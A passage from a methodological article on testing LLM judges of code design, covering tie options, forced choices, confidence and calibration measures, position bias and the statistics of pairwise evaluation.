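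The separate rates also help in choosing a prompt. For GPT-5.5, the ignore-display prompt was close to ideal, with ties on 99.5% of the borderline pairs and 1% of the moderate ones. For DeepSeek, the warning prompt was the better compromise, with rates of 97.5% and 3%. So a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another.

The researchers also tested a procedure that avoids most of the trade-off. In one call, the judge reduces both answers to a fixed list of fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, and removes the citations. In another call, it compares the two lists. With this procedure, all five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons and never chose the worse one. It costs five to six times as much as a single comparison. Because one field records missing support, the judge may find the flaw before it compares the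 answers. A version for code could list what each class creates, what it receives from outside and what it does, but a field called "coupling problems" would largely reveal the answer.

### Wording the option

Different researchers offer the judge, or a human voter, different ways to decline a choice:

| Wording | Where it appears | Problem for a test of design |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Guan and Du | Can mean "the same" or "I can't tell" |
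| Equally good | TraceJudgeBench, plain prompt | Fits badly when both versions are poor |
| Relatively the same | The chat benchmark Arena-Hard | Leaves open how small a difference must be |
| Tie or both bad | Voting sites for code | Mixes the comparison with a rating |

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces Arena-Hard's wording for a tie, "relatively the same." Arena-Hard also has two options for calling one answer slightly better, so a judge that detects a small difference can still report it. Without those options, the wording would encourage a tie whenever the difference is small.

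The voting sites let people distinguish a tie from a shared failure. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets people run two programs and vote for A, B, tie or both bad. *3DCodeBench* (2026) uses the same four options for code that builds three-dimensional models, where voters look at the finished objects. Of 2,508 votes, 192 were ties and 199 were "both bad", so a single tie button would have hidden that about half of the undecided voters thought both results were bad. Both projects count the two answers alike when they calculate how often each model wins, which is reasonable for a ranking but discards the judgement about quality.

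When a form offers "both bad", a plain "tie" starts to mean "both good", and some forms might label it that way. But two versions of `Checkout` can both be good while one is still easier to test. A judge that answers "both good" is then correct but hasn't said which version is better, much as when it gave both a 9. "Both bad" causes the same problem when one of two bad versions is less bad.

It is better to ask one thing at a time, so the tie option should repeat the criterion, as in "neither version is easier to change and test". The single ratings can show whether the code is good or bad. If the tester wants ties only when the difference doesn't matter, the prompt should define what matters, for example "choose tie if the difference would not affect the work of the experienced developers who maintain this code".

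The tester can also offer a tie on each property separately. Guan and Du give each judge one aspect to compare. In one of their examples, five judges compare two solutions to a counting problem. Four prefer the correct solution, and the one that checks units finds no meaningful difference. The two versions in the matched `Checkout` pair differ in coupling but use the same names, so a judge should pick version A on coupling and call a tie on naming. If it also prefers A's naming, its opinion of the whole design has probably influenced that answer.

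Ties also depend on the program. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties between chatbots depend more on how easy or subjective the question is than on how close the chatbots are in ability. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that people call more ties when two chatbots are closely matched, with a median of 21% compared with 11% overall, but that figure averages over many questions, so the two findings are compatible. In code, judges may call ties on a very short program because design hardly matters in it, even if they would notice the same edit in a large program. Tie rates are therefore easier to interpret if the tester reports them by program size.

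### Tie first, then a forced choice

A forced choice is enough if the tester only wants to know whether a judge can tell two designs apart. The tester also needs a tie option if the goal is to learn whether the judge considers the difference worth reporting, or if the set contains pairs that experts labelled as ties. Both questions apply to the two order modules that got a 9, so the best procedure is to allow a tie first and then force a choice.

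Within a single conversation, it is better to ask about a tie before asking for a winner, because a judge that has just named a winner would contradict itself by calling a tie. The follow-up can then be "If you could keep only one version, which would it be?" This is practical for a developer in a chat window, but a judge that has just called the versions equal may treat the follow-up as a formality.

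For a systematic test, separate conversations are safer. The tester already has a forced choice for every pair, so they only need to ask about the same pairs again with a tie allowed, then look up the forced choices for the pairs that got a tie. This measures whether the judge can tell the versions apart on a new reading, not whether it leaned one way when it called the tie.

Both questions need to be asked with the two designs in each order, and opposite winners in the two orders shouldn't count as a tie verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how relevant text passages are to a search, combines opposite winners with tie verdicts and reports tie rates of about 24% to 45%. When the judges picked a winner consistently, they were right more than 85% of the time. The combined rate doesn't separate cases where the judges saw no difference from cases where they chose by position.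 The tester should count ties in both orders, ties in one order and contradictory winners separately, and decide beforehand which of these go on to the second step, with ties in both orders the clearest choice.

Suppose experts agree on the better version in 100 pairs. With a tie allowed, the judge picks the better version in 52 pairs, picks the worse one in 8 and calls a tie in 40. When forced to choose, it picks the better version in 30 of those 40 pairs, or 75%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, but guessing alone would be unlikely to produce this result. The judge can tell at least some of these designs apart, even though it called them ties.

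High accuracy on the forced answers doesn't by itself make the ties wrong. A judge may notice that one version is slightly better and reasonably decide that the difference is too small to mention. The experts' labels are needed to separate the two cases:

| Experts' label | Forced answers near 50% | Forced answers well above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One version is better | The judge probably can't detect the difference | The judge detects the difference but doesn't report it |
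| Tie | The judge probably sees no difference either | The judge detects the edit but doesn't think it matters |

The experts named no winner in the bottom row, so "above 50%" there means that the judge more often picks the version the edit was supposed to improve. The checks for position and style apply to every cell.

A judge that calls a tie has already had the chance to compare the two versions, so its forced answers may well be less accurate than those given after equal single ratings. If the forced answers after a tie are right only 56% of the time, as in the threshold example, the tester would need more than 500 tied pairs to distinguish them reliably from guessing.

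## Asking for confidence or strength of preference

A forced choice produces the same one-letter answer whether the difference between two designs is obvious or barely noticeable. The tester can ask for more detail, but prompts for it often mix three quantities: how sure the judge is that design A is better, how much better A is, and how often the judge would choose A again.

Two small pairs show how these can differ. In one, version A gives the tax rate a name:

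```python
# Version A
TAX_RATE = 0.2

def total(price):
    return price * (1 + TAX_RATE)

# Version B
def total(price):
    return price * (1 + 0.2)
```

In the other, version A looks up the payment provider in a table, while version B calls the shop's only provider directly:

```python
# Version A
PROVIDERS = {"card": card_company}

def pay(order):
    return PROVIDERS[order.provider].charge(order.card, order.total)

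# Version B
def pay(order):
    return card_company.charge(order.card, order.total)
```

Most programmers would prefer the named tax rate, though it makes little difference in a program this short. The table of providers is valuable if the shop adds more of them and clutter if it doesn't. A judge that knows nothing about the shop's plans might reasonably give these answers:

| | Named tax rate | Table of providers |
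|---|---|---|
| Chance that A is better | 97% | 60% |
| Size of the difference | Slight | Large, if the shop adds providers |
| Choices of A in 100 repeats | 100 | 100 |

The repeats give the same result because a judge that always picks the likelier answer picks A every time, whether A's probability is 60% or 97%. "How strongly do you prefer A?" could refer to any of the three rows. The distinction matters for the two order modules that both got a 9. If the judge is sure that the difference is slight, the equal ratings may be justified. If it is unsure which module is better, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may lack information about the shop.

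### Five ways to collect an answer

| Format | What the tester asks or does | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "How confident are you, from 1 to 5?" | Sureness, in undefined units |
| Stated probability | "What is the probability that A is better?" | Sureness |
| Token probabilities | Reads the model's probabilities for the letters A and B | Chance of the same choice |
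| Graded scale | "Is A much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse?" | Size of the difference |
| Repeats and order swaps | Asks again, in both orders | Chance of the same choice |

A stated probability can be checked only if it refers to a claim that can turn out true or false. "Design A is better" is too vague to check, so the prompt could ask for the probability that most experienced developers would find A easier to change and test. The tester can compare the answer with the experts' labels, although the judge is then predicting other people's opinions as well as giving its own.

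Landesberg turns token probabilities into a confidence by dividing the larger of the two letters' probabilities by their sum. If the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. With ordinary random sampling, the same judge would choose A in about 80 of every 100 repeats that produce one of the letters.

This works only if the judge answers without explaining first, because an explanation narrows the spread of probabilities for a choice even more than for a rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured a standard deviation of 0.065, on a scale from 0 to 1, when GPT-4o compared pairs of chat answers without explaining first, and 0.002 when it explained first. Even after an explanation, repeating the whole question can reveal doubt, because a new explanation may lead to a different verdict.

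Each level of a graded scale needs a description, as on a rating scale. "Much better" could mean that a typical change affects one place instead of several, and "slightly better" that it affects the same places but is easier to test. The scale records the strength of a preference, and it still forces a choice unless it includes a middle option for ties.

Asking for confidence or strength of preference in the same reply as the choice could change the choice. The tester should therefore measure accuracy from plain forced choices and collect confidence and strength in separate conversations.

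### Calibration and the Brier score

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match the results. Of all the pairs in which it gives version A an 80% chance, A should be better in about 80%. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, measures the distance between probabilities and results:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the judge gives to A, and o is 1 if A is the better version and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and the judge does best by stating the true rate at which A is better. If a judge says 80% for each of ten pairs and A is better in eight of them, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. If the judge had said 100% each time, each of the two misses would have added 1 to the sum, for a score of 0.20. If it had said 50% each time, the score would have been 0.25.

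A good Brier score can come from calibration or from telling the pairs apart. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, separate the two with a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The formula groups the pairs by the probability the judge gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's pairs in which A was better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it is high when the judge's answers sort the pairs into likely and unlikely wins for A. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share and equals 0.25 when A was better in half the pairs.

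These three invented judges each see such a set:

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% or 0%, right 70% of the time | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The judge that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between any two designs. The judge that reports certainty picks the better design 70% of the time but has the worst Brier score of the three. A tester who chose by Brier score alone would therefore prefer the first judge to the second, whose only fault is overconfidence.

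Some studies score a judge's confidence in its own choice instead, so o is 1 when the choice was right. A judge that is right on 75% of pairs and always reports 75% is then perfectly calibrated. It can tell designs apart, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong choices, so it can't help find the mistakes.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Landesberg tested both kinds of probability on 490 pairs of chat answers. The table groups the pairs by the probability that the judge gave to answer A:

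| Range | Average stated probability | A was better | Average token probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap between probability and result, with each probability range weighted equally, was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two outer ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so the error on a typical pair was probably larger than 0.27.

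Stated probabilities also separated the pairs better. From the lowest range to the highest, A's share of wins rose from 12% to 76%, compared with 31% to 61% for token probabilities. But only the lowest and highest ranges were informative, which in effect left the judge with three useful answers: probably A, probably B and don't know. In the three middle ranges, A won 41%, 53% and 46% of pairs, so a stated 69% was no better a sign that A would win than a stated 43%.

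Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty. The prompt called for a single number with no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge deliberated. Landesberg also recommends stated probabilities over confidence scores from 1 to 5, but gives calibration figures only for the two kinds of probability.

### Intervals around a single rating

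A judge can also report its confidence in a single rating. Landesberg asked for a score and a 95% interval for each chat answer, meaning a range that should contain the correct score 95% of the time. The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were too narrow.

The width of the intervals still helped show where the judge had chosen badly. On 500 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg calculated how much better the best answer was than the one the judge chose. This loss had a correlation of 0.26 with interval width, but only 0.01 with the gap between the judge's top two scores, which was nearly always zero. The average loss was 3.6 times as high for the fifth of prompts with the widest intervals as for the fifth with the narrowest.

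Wide intervals were better at flagging large mistakes than mistakes in general. Interval width had a correlation of only 0.08 with being wrong, but among the wrong choices, its correlation with the size of the loss was 0.34. If a team could have a quarter of the prompts checked by something more reliable than the judge, picking those with the widest intervals would have achieved 26% of the benefit that the best possible selection had over a random one.

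The spread of five repeated scores predicted the loss equally well, with a correlation of 0.26, so a tester who has already repeated the ratings may not need to ask for intervals. The correlation between interval width and loss may also be weaker than these figures suggest, since it was only 0.10 in another of Landesberg's comparisons, with 300 prompts.

Intervals might reveal a difference between the two order modules. If the judge gives both a 9, with ranges of 8.5 to 9.5 for the separated version and 6 to 9.5 for OrderManager, it has responded to something that the scores don't show. Landesberg used intervals to find risky prompts and didn't test whether intervals rank tied answers correctly, so a tester would have to check that on labelled pairs.

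### Confidence scores cluster too

Confidence scores can be just as compressed as single ratings, so asking for them may not recover the differences those ratings hide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, a few of them about code. The models then gave seven self-ratings from 1 to 10, including their confidence and the effort required. They gave the maximum score 37.3% of the time for confidence, compared with 6.0% for effort. Scores with little spread also tended to be worse at predicting which answers were wrong.

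All 12 models were overconfident on the hard tasks. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.20 to 0.63. Effort ratings generally predicted failure better than confidence did, but on hard coding tasks, confidence was the best single predictor more often than any other rating. Asking a judge how hard a comparison of code was may therefore not be better than asking how sure it is. However, these models were assessing their own answers, and judging two designs by someone else is a different task.

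Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found even stronger clustering on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Six models reported their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95 and was right on 85% of those answers. The models with the most concentrated reports also tended to have the least informative ones.

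Replacing the scale from 0 to 100 with one from 0 to 20 helped a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what each model's accuracy would allow, where 1 means no information was lost. With the shorter scale, the result rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Starting the scale at 60 instead of 0 didn't spread the answers out, because the models still answered near the top.

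A scale from 0 to 5 gave the least informative confidence for every model, which is a reason to avoid the common 1-to-5 format. The size of the disadvantage is uncertain because Dai and Wang counted a report as confident only if it was above 90% or 95% of the range, so only a 5 qualified on the 0-to-5 scale. For a test of design, asking for "chances out of 20" would be a reasonable starting point.

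Judges can also be highly confident in choices that are wrong or contradictory. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports that one judge, Gemma, averaged 0.979 confidence when it chose the more relevant of two passages and 0.964 when it chose the less relevant one. In about 75% of the cases where swapping the passages' order reversed a judge's preference, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

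Probabilities therefore need averaging over both presentation orders, as choices do. If a judge gives the separated order module a 95% chance when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the average is 67.5%, so some preference for that version remains.

Averaging a judge's token probabilities across both presentation orders before choosing a verdict helps some judges more than others. With a tie option, Llama-3.1-8B's written verdicts were only 56.7% accurate because opposite verdicts from the two orders cancelled out. When Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged the probabilities first, its accuracy rose to 73.1%. The same change raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

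### Two, three or five levels of preference

Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared three scales for stating a preference between chat answers. The two-point scale allows only A or B, the three-point scale adds a tie, and the five-point scale separates "slightly better" from "significantly better". GPT-4o answered without an explanation here and Llama-3.1-8B with one:

| Scale | GPT-4o accuracy, RewardBench | GPT-4o squared error, RewardBench | GPT-4o squared error, MT-Bench | Llama accuracy, RewardBench |
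|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 90.5% | 0.077 | 0.101 | 74.2% |
| Three points | 90.4% | 0.078 | 0.097 | 73.2% |
| Five points | 89.5% | 0.106 | 0.087 | 70.0% |

More levels didn't make either judge better at picking the winner, and Llama got noticeably worse. The researchers conclude that the two-point scale works best overall.

The results for squared error are more mixed. The five-point scale had the highest error on RewardBench, where every pair has a definite winner and the squared error is a Brier score. It had the lowest error on MT-Bench, where several people judged many of the pairs and the target is the average of their votes. A judge does well on MT-Bench by predicting how divided people were.

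The way the researchers converted the answers may explain part of this contrast. They gave the five options values from −2 to 2 and reduced the final prediction when the judge's probabilities were spread over several options. This confuses the size of a difference with the certainty that it exists. For example, if a judge puts all its probability on A being better, split evenly between "slightly" and "significantly", its prediction for A is 0.875 instead of 1. Reducing the prediction helps when people disagree but lowers accuracy when the winner is clear.

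Explaining first also affected choices and probabilities differently. With the two-point scale on MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3% on the pairs where people agreed, but worsened its squared error over all pairs from 0.101 to 0.136. A tester who wants the most accurate choices may therefore need a different prompt from one who wants meaningful probabilities.

For matched pairs of code, the graded scale is best used only to measure the size of a difference. The pairs already have labels for small, moderate and large differences, so the tester can check whether the judge answers "much better" more often as the difference grows. If it gives that answer equally often for one class that creates its own gateway and for a whole module of such classes, its answers don't measure size. The tester can also include identical pairs, because a judge that calls one of two identical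 programs "much better" isn't basing its answer on the code.

### Confidence in judgements of code

Recent studies of confidence and code mostly concern programs that the model wrote or edited itself. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes calibration as underexplored in software engineering and reviews earlier work which found that neither token probabilities nor self-assessments reliably match whether generated code works. The study compares models' confidence with the vulnerabilities in their code. Vulnerabilities are a closer measure of quality than passing tests, but they don't measure maintainability.

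*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) gives a real example of calibration without discrimination. When models revised code, a single confidence score for the whole revision was prone to "single bin collapse", in which all the scores fall in the same narrow range. If that range matches the overall success rate, the calibration error is low, but the scores don't show which revisions are wrong. Scores based on smaller parts of the output, such as its least probable token, consistently did better. The study also reports how many ranges the scores occupy, which testers should report for judges too.

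Amin and colleagues' contest judges came closer to the task here because they assessed programs that other people and models had written. But they estimated the probability that a program would pass, not how good its design was.

Calibrating a judge's confidence on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, which are easy to label, may not make that confidence reliable for design. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this kind of transfer between domains and treats it as a way for judges' probabilities to go wrong. With code, a judge that is rightly confident about a crash may report the same confidence about coupling, with less reason.

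The correction should therefore come from many labelled design pairs. If a range contains 20 pairs and the judge is right on 16, its true accuracy in that range could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With a few hundred pairs, two or three broad ranges will give more reliable results than ten narrow ones.

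## Analysing ratings, choices and ties from the same pairs

The tester has single ratings, forced choices and tie verdicts for the same pairs, and has to compare them pair by pair. Totals for each format can't show whether the choices succeeded on the same pairs where the ratings failed.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A judge rates both versions in 100 matched pairs, then makes a forced choice on every pair in both orders:

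| Single ratings | Better version in both orders | Choice changes with order | Worse version in both orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 26 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Equal | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong order | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 66 | 24 | 10 | 100 |

The single ratings have a tie-adjusted accuracy of 60%. Average scores would make the judge look even less discerning. If unequal ratings always differ by one point, the better versions average only 0.2 points more than the worse ones, although the judge ordered three times as many pairs correctly as incorrectly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) describes the same problem in rankings of chat models. Most scores were so similar that their means and medians were of little use, while converting the scores for each prompt into wins and losses preserved the small differences.

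The key result is the judge's accuracy on the 60 pairs in the row for equal ratings, which is (36 + 18/2) / 60 = 75% if each order-dependent pair counts as half correct.

A sign test shows whether guessing could explain this. It leaves out the 18 order-dependent pairs and compares the 36 consistent successes with the six consistent failures. A judge that guesses, or that always picks the same position, is no more likely to be consistently right than consistently wrong. If both outcomes were equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6, in either direction, would be about 3 in a million.

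The tester also needs a confidence interval, because the sign test doesn't show how accurate the judge is. The usual method starts from the standard deviation of the 60 results, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0. Here the standard deviation is 0.338, so the standard error is 0.338 / √60 = 0.044 and the 95% interval is 66% to 84%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method makes intervals too narrow for small sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. One alternative they recommend is a Bayesian interval, which here starts by treating every mix of the three outcomes as equally likely, then updates on the counts 36, 18 and 6. The resulting interval is about 65% to 82%, so the choice of method makes little difference for this judge.

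Suppose the judge is allowed to call ties but does so in both orders on only 12 of the 60 pairs. Then most of its equal ratings don't reflect a settled view that the versions are equally good. If it did so on 50 pairs, the equal ratings would look more like a judgement that the differences were too small to matter.

### A judge with the same ratings and weaker choices

A second invented judge also gives equal ratings to 60 of the 100 pairs. On those 60, it picks the better version in both orders 12 times, picks the worse version in both orders 10 times, and changes its choice with the order 38 times. Its accuracy is (12 + 19) / 60, or about 52%, with an interval of 44% to 59%. A sign test on 12 against 10 gives a probability of 0.83, which is consistent with guessing. If this judge also calls a tie on 40 of the 60 pairs, the results from all three formats agree. Its equal ratings may reflect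 a real inability to tell the versions apart, because even seeing them together doesn't help it find the better one.

The word "may" is needed because the interval still includes a modest ability. Wrong labels also pull accuracy towards 50%, and the criterion may have been unclear from the question.

Suppose that, of the 38 order-dependent pairs, the judge picked the first version both times in 30 and the second version both times in eight. It was then right 70% of the time when the better version came first and 33% when it came second. Averaging the log-odds, as in the earlier correction for position bias, gives 52%, so correcting for the bias doesn't reveal a clear overall preference for the better design.

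A judge that often changes its mind is not necessarily guessing. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. Each pair consisted of a published design and a copy with one planted flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design about 66% of the time but chose it in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. Its choice therefore changed with the order on about 46% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on about 11%. It was consistently right about four times as often as it was consistently wrong, whereas the invented judge's 12 and 10 are almost equal.

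The researchers also had another model read the explanations for choices that were right in only one order. In 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6's explanation identified the planted flaw. They conclude that such successes are usually not lucky guesses. But the flaw was almost the only difference between the two plans, so an explanation could hardly avoid discussing it, and discussing it doesn't show that the model knew which plan was better. In one example, a model criticised the flawed plan for excluding certain failures when that plan came second, but praised the same exclusion when it came first.

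### What each pattern permits

The table assumes that the labels are sound and that the judge has passed the control pairs. In the forced-choice column, "right" and "wrong" mean that the judge made the right or wrong choice in both orders.

| Single ratings | Forced choices | Ties when allowed | Conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly equal | Mostly right | Rare | The judge can tell the versions apart together, but its scores don't show it | Try a finer scale or a reference program |
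| Mostly equal | Mostly right | Frequent | The judge detects the difference but doesn't report it | Ask experts whether the difference matters |
| Mostly equal | Order-dependent | Rare | There is no good evidence of discrimination, and position may be deciding | Let the judge reason first |
| Mostly equal | Order-dependent | Frequent | The judge probably sees no difference of this size | Try larger differences |
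| Mostly equal | Mostly wrong | Either | The judge responds to something but prefers the other version | Recheck the labels and use reversed-style pairs |
| Mostly in the right order | Mostly right | Rare | Both formats work for differences of this size | Try smaller differences |
| Mostly in the right order | Wrong or order-dependent | Either | Comparing the versions makes the judge less accurate | Have it review each version separately first |
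| Mostly in the wrong order | Mostly right | Either | The judge applies a different standard when it sees both | Compare its reasons in the two formats |

Real results will often mix patterns. For example, choices may be mostly right on coupling but depend on order on naming, so the tester should fill in the table separately for each property.

Splitting the results into five properties at three sizes produces 15 tests. If the tests are independent and the judge can't discriminate at all, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library with two standard corrections for multiple testing. The tester can also name one main test in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

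### The pair is the unit of analysis

Suppose the tester asks for each of the 60 forced choices ten times in each order. That makes 1,200 answers, and if 900 are right, treating them as independent gives an interval of 75% plus or minus 2.5 points. The interval is far too narrow, because twenty answers about one pair of `Checkout` classes say little about other programs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the name for this mistake, "sacrificial pseudoreplication", and a formula for its size:

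design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per pair and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same pair. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect with 20 answers is 8.6, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 7 points on either side.

Instead of estimating ρ, the tester can use a simpler method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. In a test of design, each pair then contributes one number.

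Pairs can also depend on each other. If the 60 pairs come from only 12 programs, each edited in five ways, a judge may get all five pairs from one program wrong for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.3 within programs, the design effect is 2.2, and the interval for the judge with 75% accuracy widens from 66–84% to about 62–88%. On three real benchmarks, Miller found that this kind of adjustment multiplied the standard errors by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. The 1.88 came from a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, which is much like a set with the same program edited in several ways.

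Twelve programs are also too few for the standard adjustment to work well. *GYROval* gives a usual minimum of about 50 groups and puts the false positive rate with 11 to 20 groups at 8% to 12%, instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that even adjusted intervals were too narrow in small sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Making one edit to each of 60 programs avoids the problem much more easily.

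### What repeats can and can't fix

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from testing one set of questions rather than another. Repeating the questions reduces only prediction noise. A judge that gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair has no prediction noise, but its accuracy on 60 pairs can still differ a lot from its accuracy on all the programs it might see.

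In Miller's example, a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With K answers per question, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K) / 3 times the variance with one answer. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

New pairs are usually a better use of calls than repeats, but they need expert labels, so repeats may still be worthwhile. In tests of correctness, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when comparing two models on the same questions, so averaging repeats helped a lot.

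Miller advises against turning off random sampling to reduce noise, because this can also change the accuracy. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of picking the better version in every pair. Without random sampling, it would pick the better version every time and score 100%. Either setting can be reasonable, but the tester should choose one before the test.

### Results by size of difference

The figure of 75% depends on the mix of pairs. Here are the 60 tied pairs from the worked example, divided by the size of the design difference:

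| Difference | All pairs | Equal ratings | Right in both orders | Order-dependent | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 34 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 65% |
| Moderate | 35 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% |
| Large | 25 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A set with only small differences would have given 65%, with an interval of 53% to 77%. The steady rise is evidence that the judge responds to quality, as it was for GPT-5's choices between chat answers.

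The 100% for large differences comes from six pairs. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero because all six results are the same. Wilson's interval, another method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 61% to 100%.

Easy pairs can inflate a result even when the judge is no better at the hard ones. When Landesberg added comparisons with deliberately unhelpful chat answers, the share of unequal pairs ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and the correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The main accuracy figure should therefore exclude control pairs with a plainly broken program.

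Two judges' accuracies on tied pairs aren't directly comparable, because each judge ties different pairs. A judge that ties only the hardest pairs may have a lower accuracy on them than a judge that ties nearly everything. To compare judges, it is better to use their forced choices on all the pairs.

### Equal effort for both formats

To compare the formats themselves, the tester can use all 100 pairs. In the worked example, the forced choices were right 78% of the time and the ratings 60%. Because both results come from the same pairs, it is best to subtract the rating score from the forced-choice score within each pair and calculate the interval from those differences. Forced choice has an advantage of 18 points, with an interval of 11 to 25. Treating the results as if they came from different pairs would widen the interval to between 9 and 27, because some pairs are easy or hard in both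 formats.

This comparison gives each format the same number of calls, two ratings or two choices per pair. With more than two designs, forced choice takes more calls. Rating n designs takes n calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1), so four designs need four ratings or 12 choices. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* therefore limits the number of comparisons to the number of ratings. Even with two designs, forced choice uses about twice as much input text because each call contains both programs.

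Each format should also get a fair procedure. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared paired choices with probability-weighted single ratings of texts, for qualities such as the negativity of political advertisements. The ratings tended to work better and cost less. The task was to place many different texts on a scale, which suits ratings better than comparing matched pairs does. Still, the result shows that a method that beats one whole-number score may not beat single ratings in general.

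### How many pairs the test needs

Before collecting any answers, the tester should decide how small an advantage over guessing the test must be able to detect. A simplified version of Miller's formula gives the number of tied pairs:

n = 7.85 × variance / (accuracy − 0.5)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the 5% significance level. The variance comes from the results scored as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a small pilot can supply an estimate. In the worked example it is about 0.114. The last column uses the design effect of 2.2 from the case with five edits per program:

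| True accuracy on tied pairs | Tied pairs needed | Total pairs if 60% tie | Total with five edits per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 360 | 600 | 1,320 |
| 60% | 90 | 150 | 330 |
| 65% | 40 | 67 | 147 |

A judge whose choices never depend on the order needs about twice as many pairs at these accuracies, because it has no half points to make its results less variable. The worked example had enough tied pairs to detect an accuracy of 65% but not 55%, which is another reason not to conclude that the judge with 52% accuracy cannot discriminate at all.

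### What success in the easier format shows

A judge may give two designs the same score but reliably pick the better one. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give an early version of the argument that the easier format reveals the true ability. They borrow the term "task demands" from child psychology, where it means the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies of six to nine months look towards named objects long before they can say the words, so a vocabulary test that required speech would miss what they know.

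Hu and Frank gave 13 language models the same problems in more and less demanding formats. In one comparison, a model had to either write the next digits in a pattern or choose among given answers. Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. They found a similar change in one model during its training. The exceptions were one family of models, which mostly showed little change with size, and a set of trick questions, where the effect wasn't statistically significant.

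They argue that a format with fewer demands is a purer test, though not necessarily an easier one. In arithmetic, larger numbers make the problem itself harder, while presenting the sum as a story adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic. By this reasoning, turning an opinion of a design into a score out of ten is an extra demand, and a forced choice removes it.

The analogy is imperfect because choosing among given digits doesn't change the pattern the model has to understand, while a forced choice between two designs adds a second program, which may reveal a flaw in the first that the judge would otherwise have missed. Noticing tight coupling without seeing an alternative is arguably part of reviewing code, so a forced choice leaves out part of what the test should measure.

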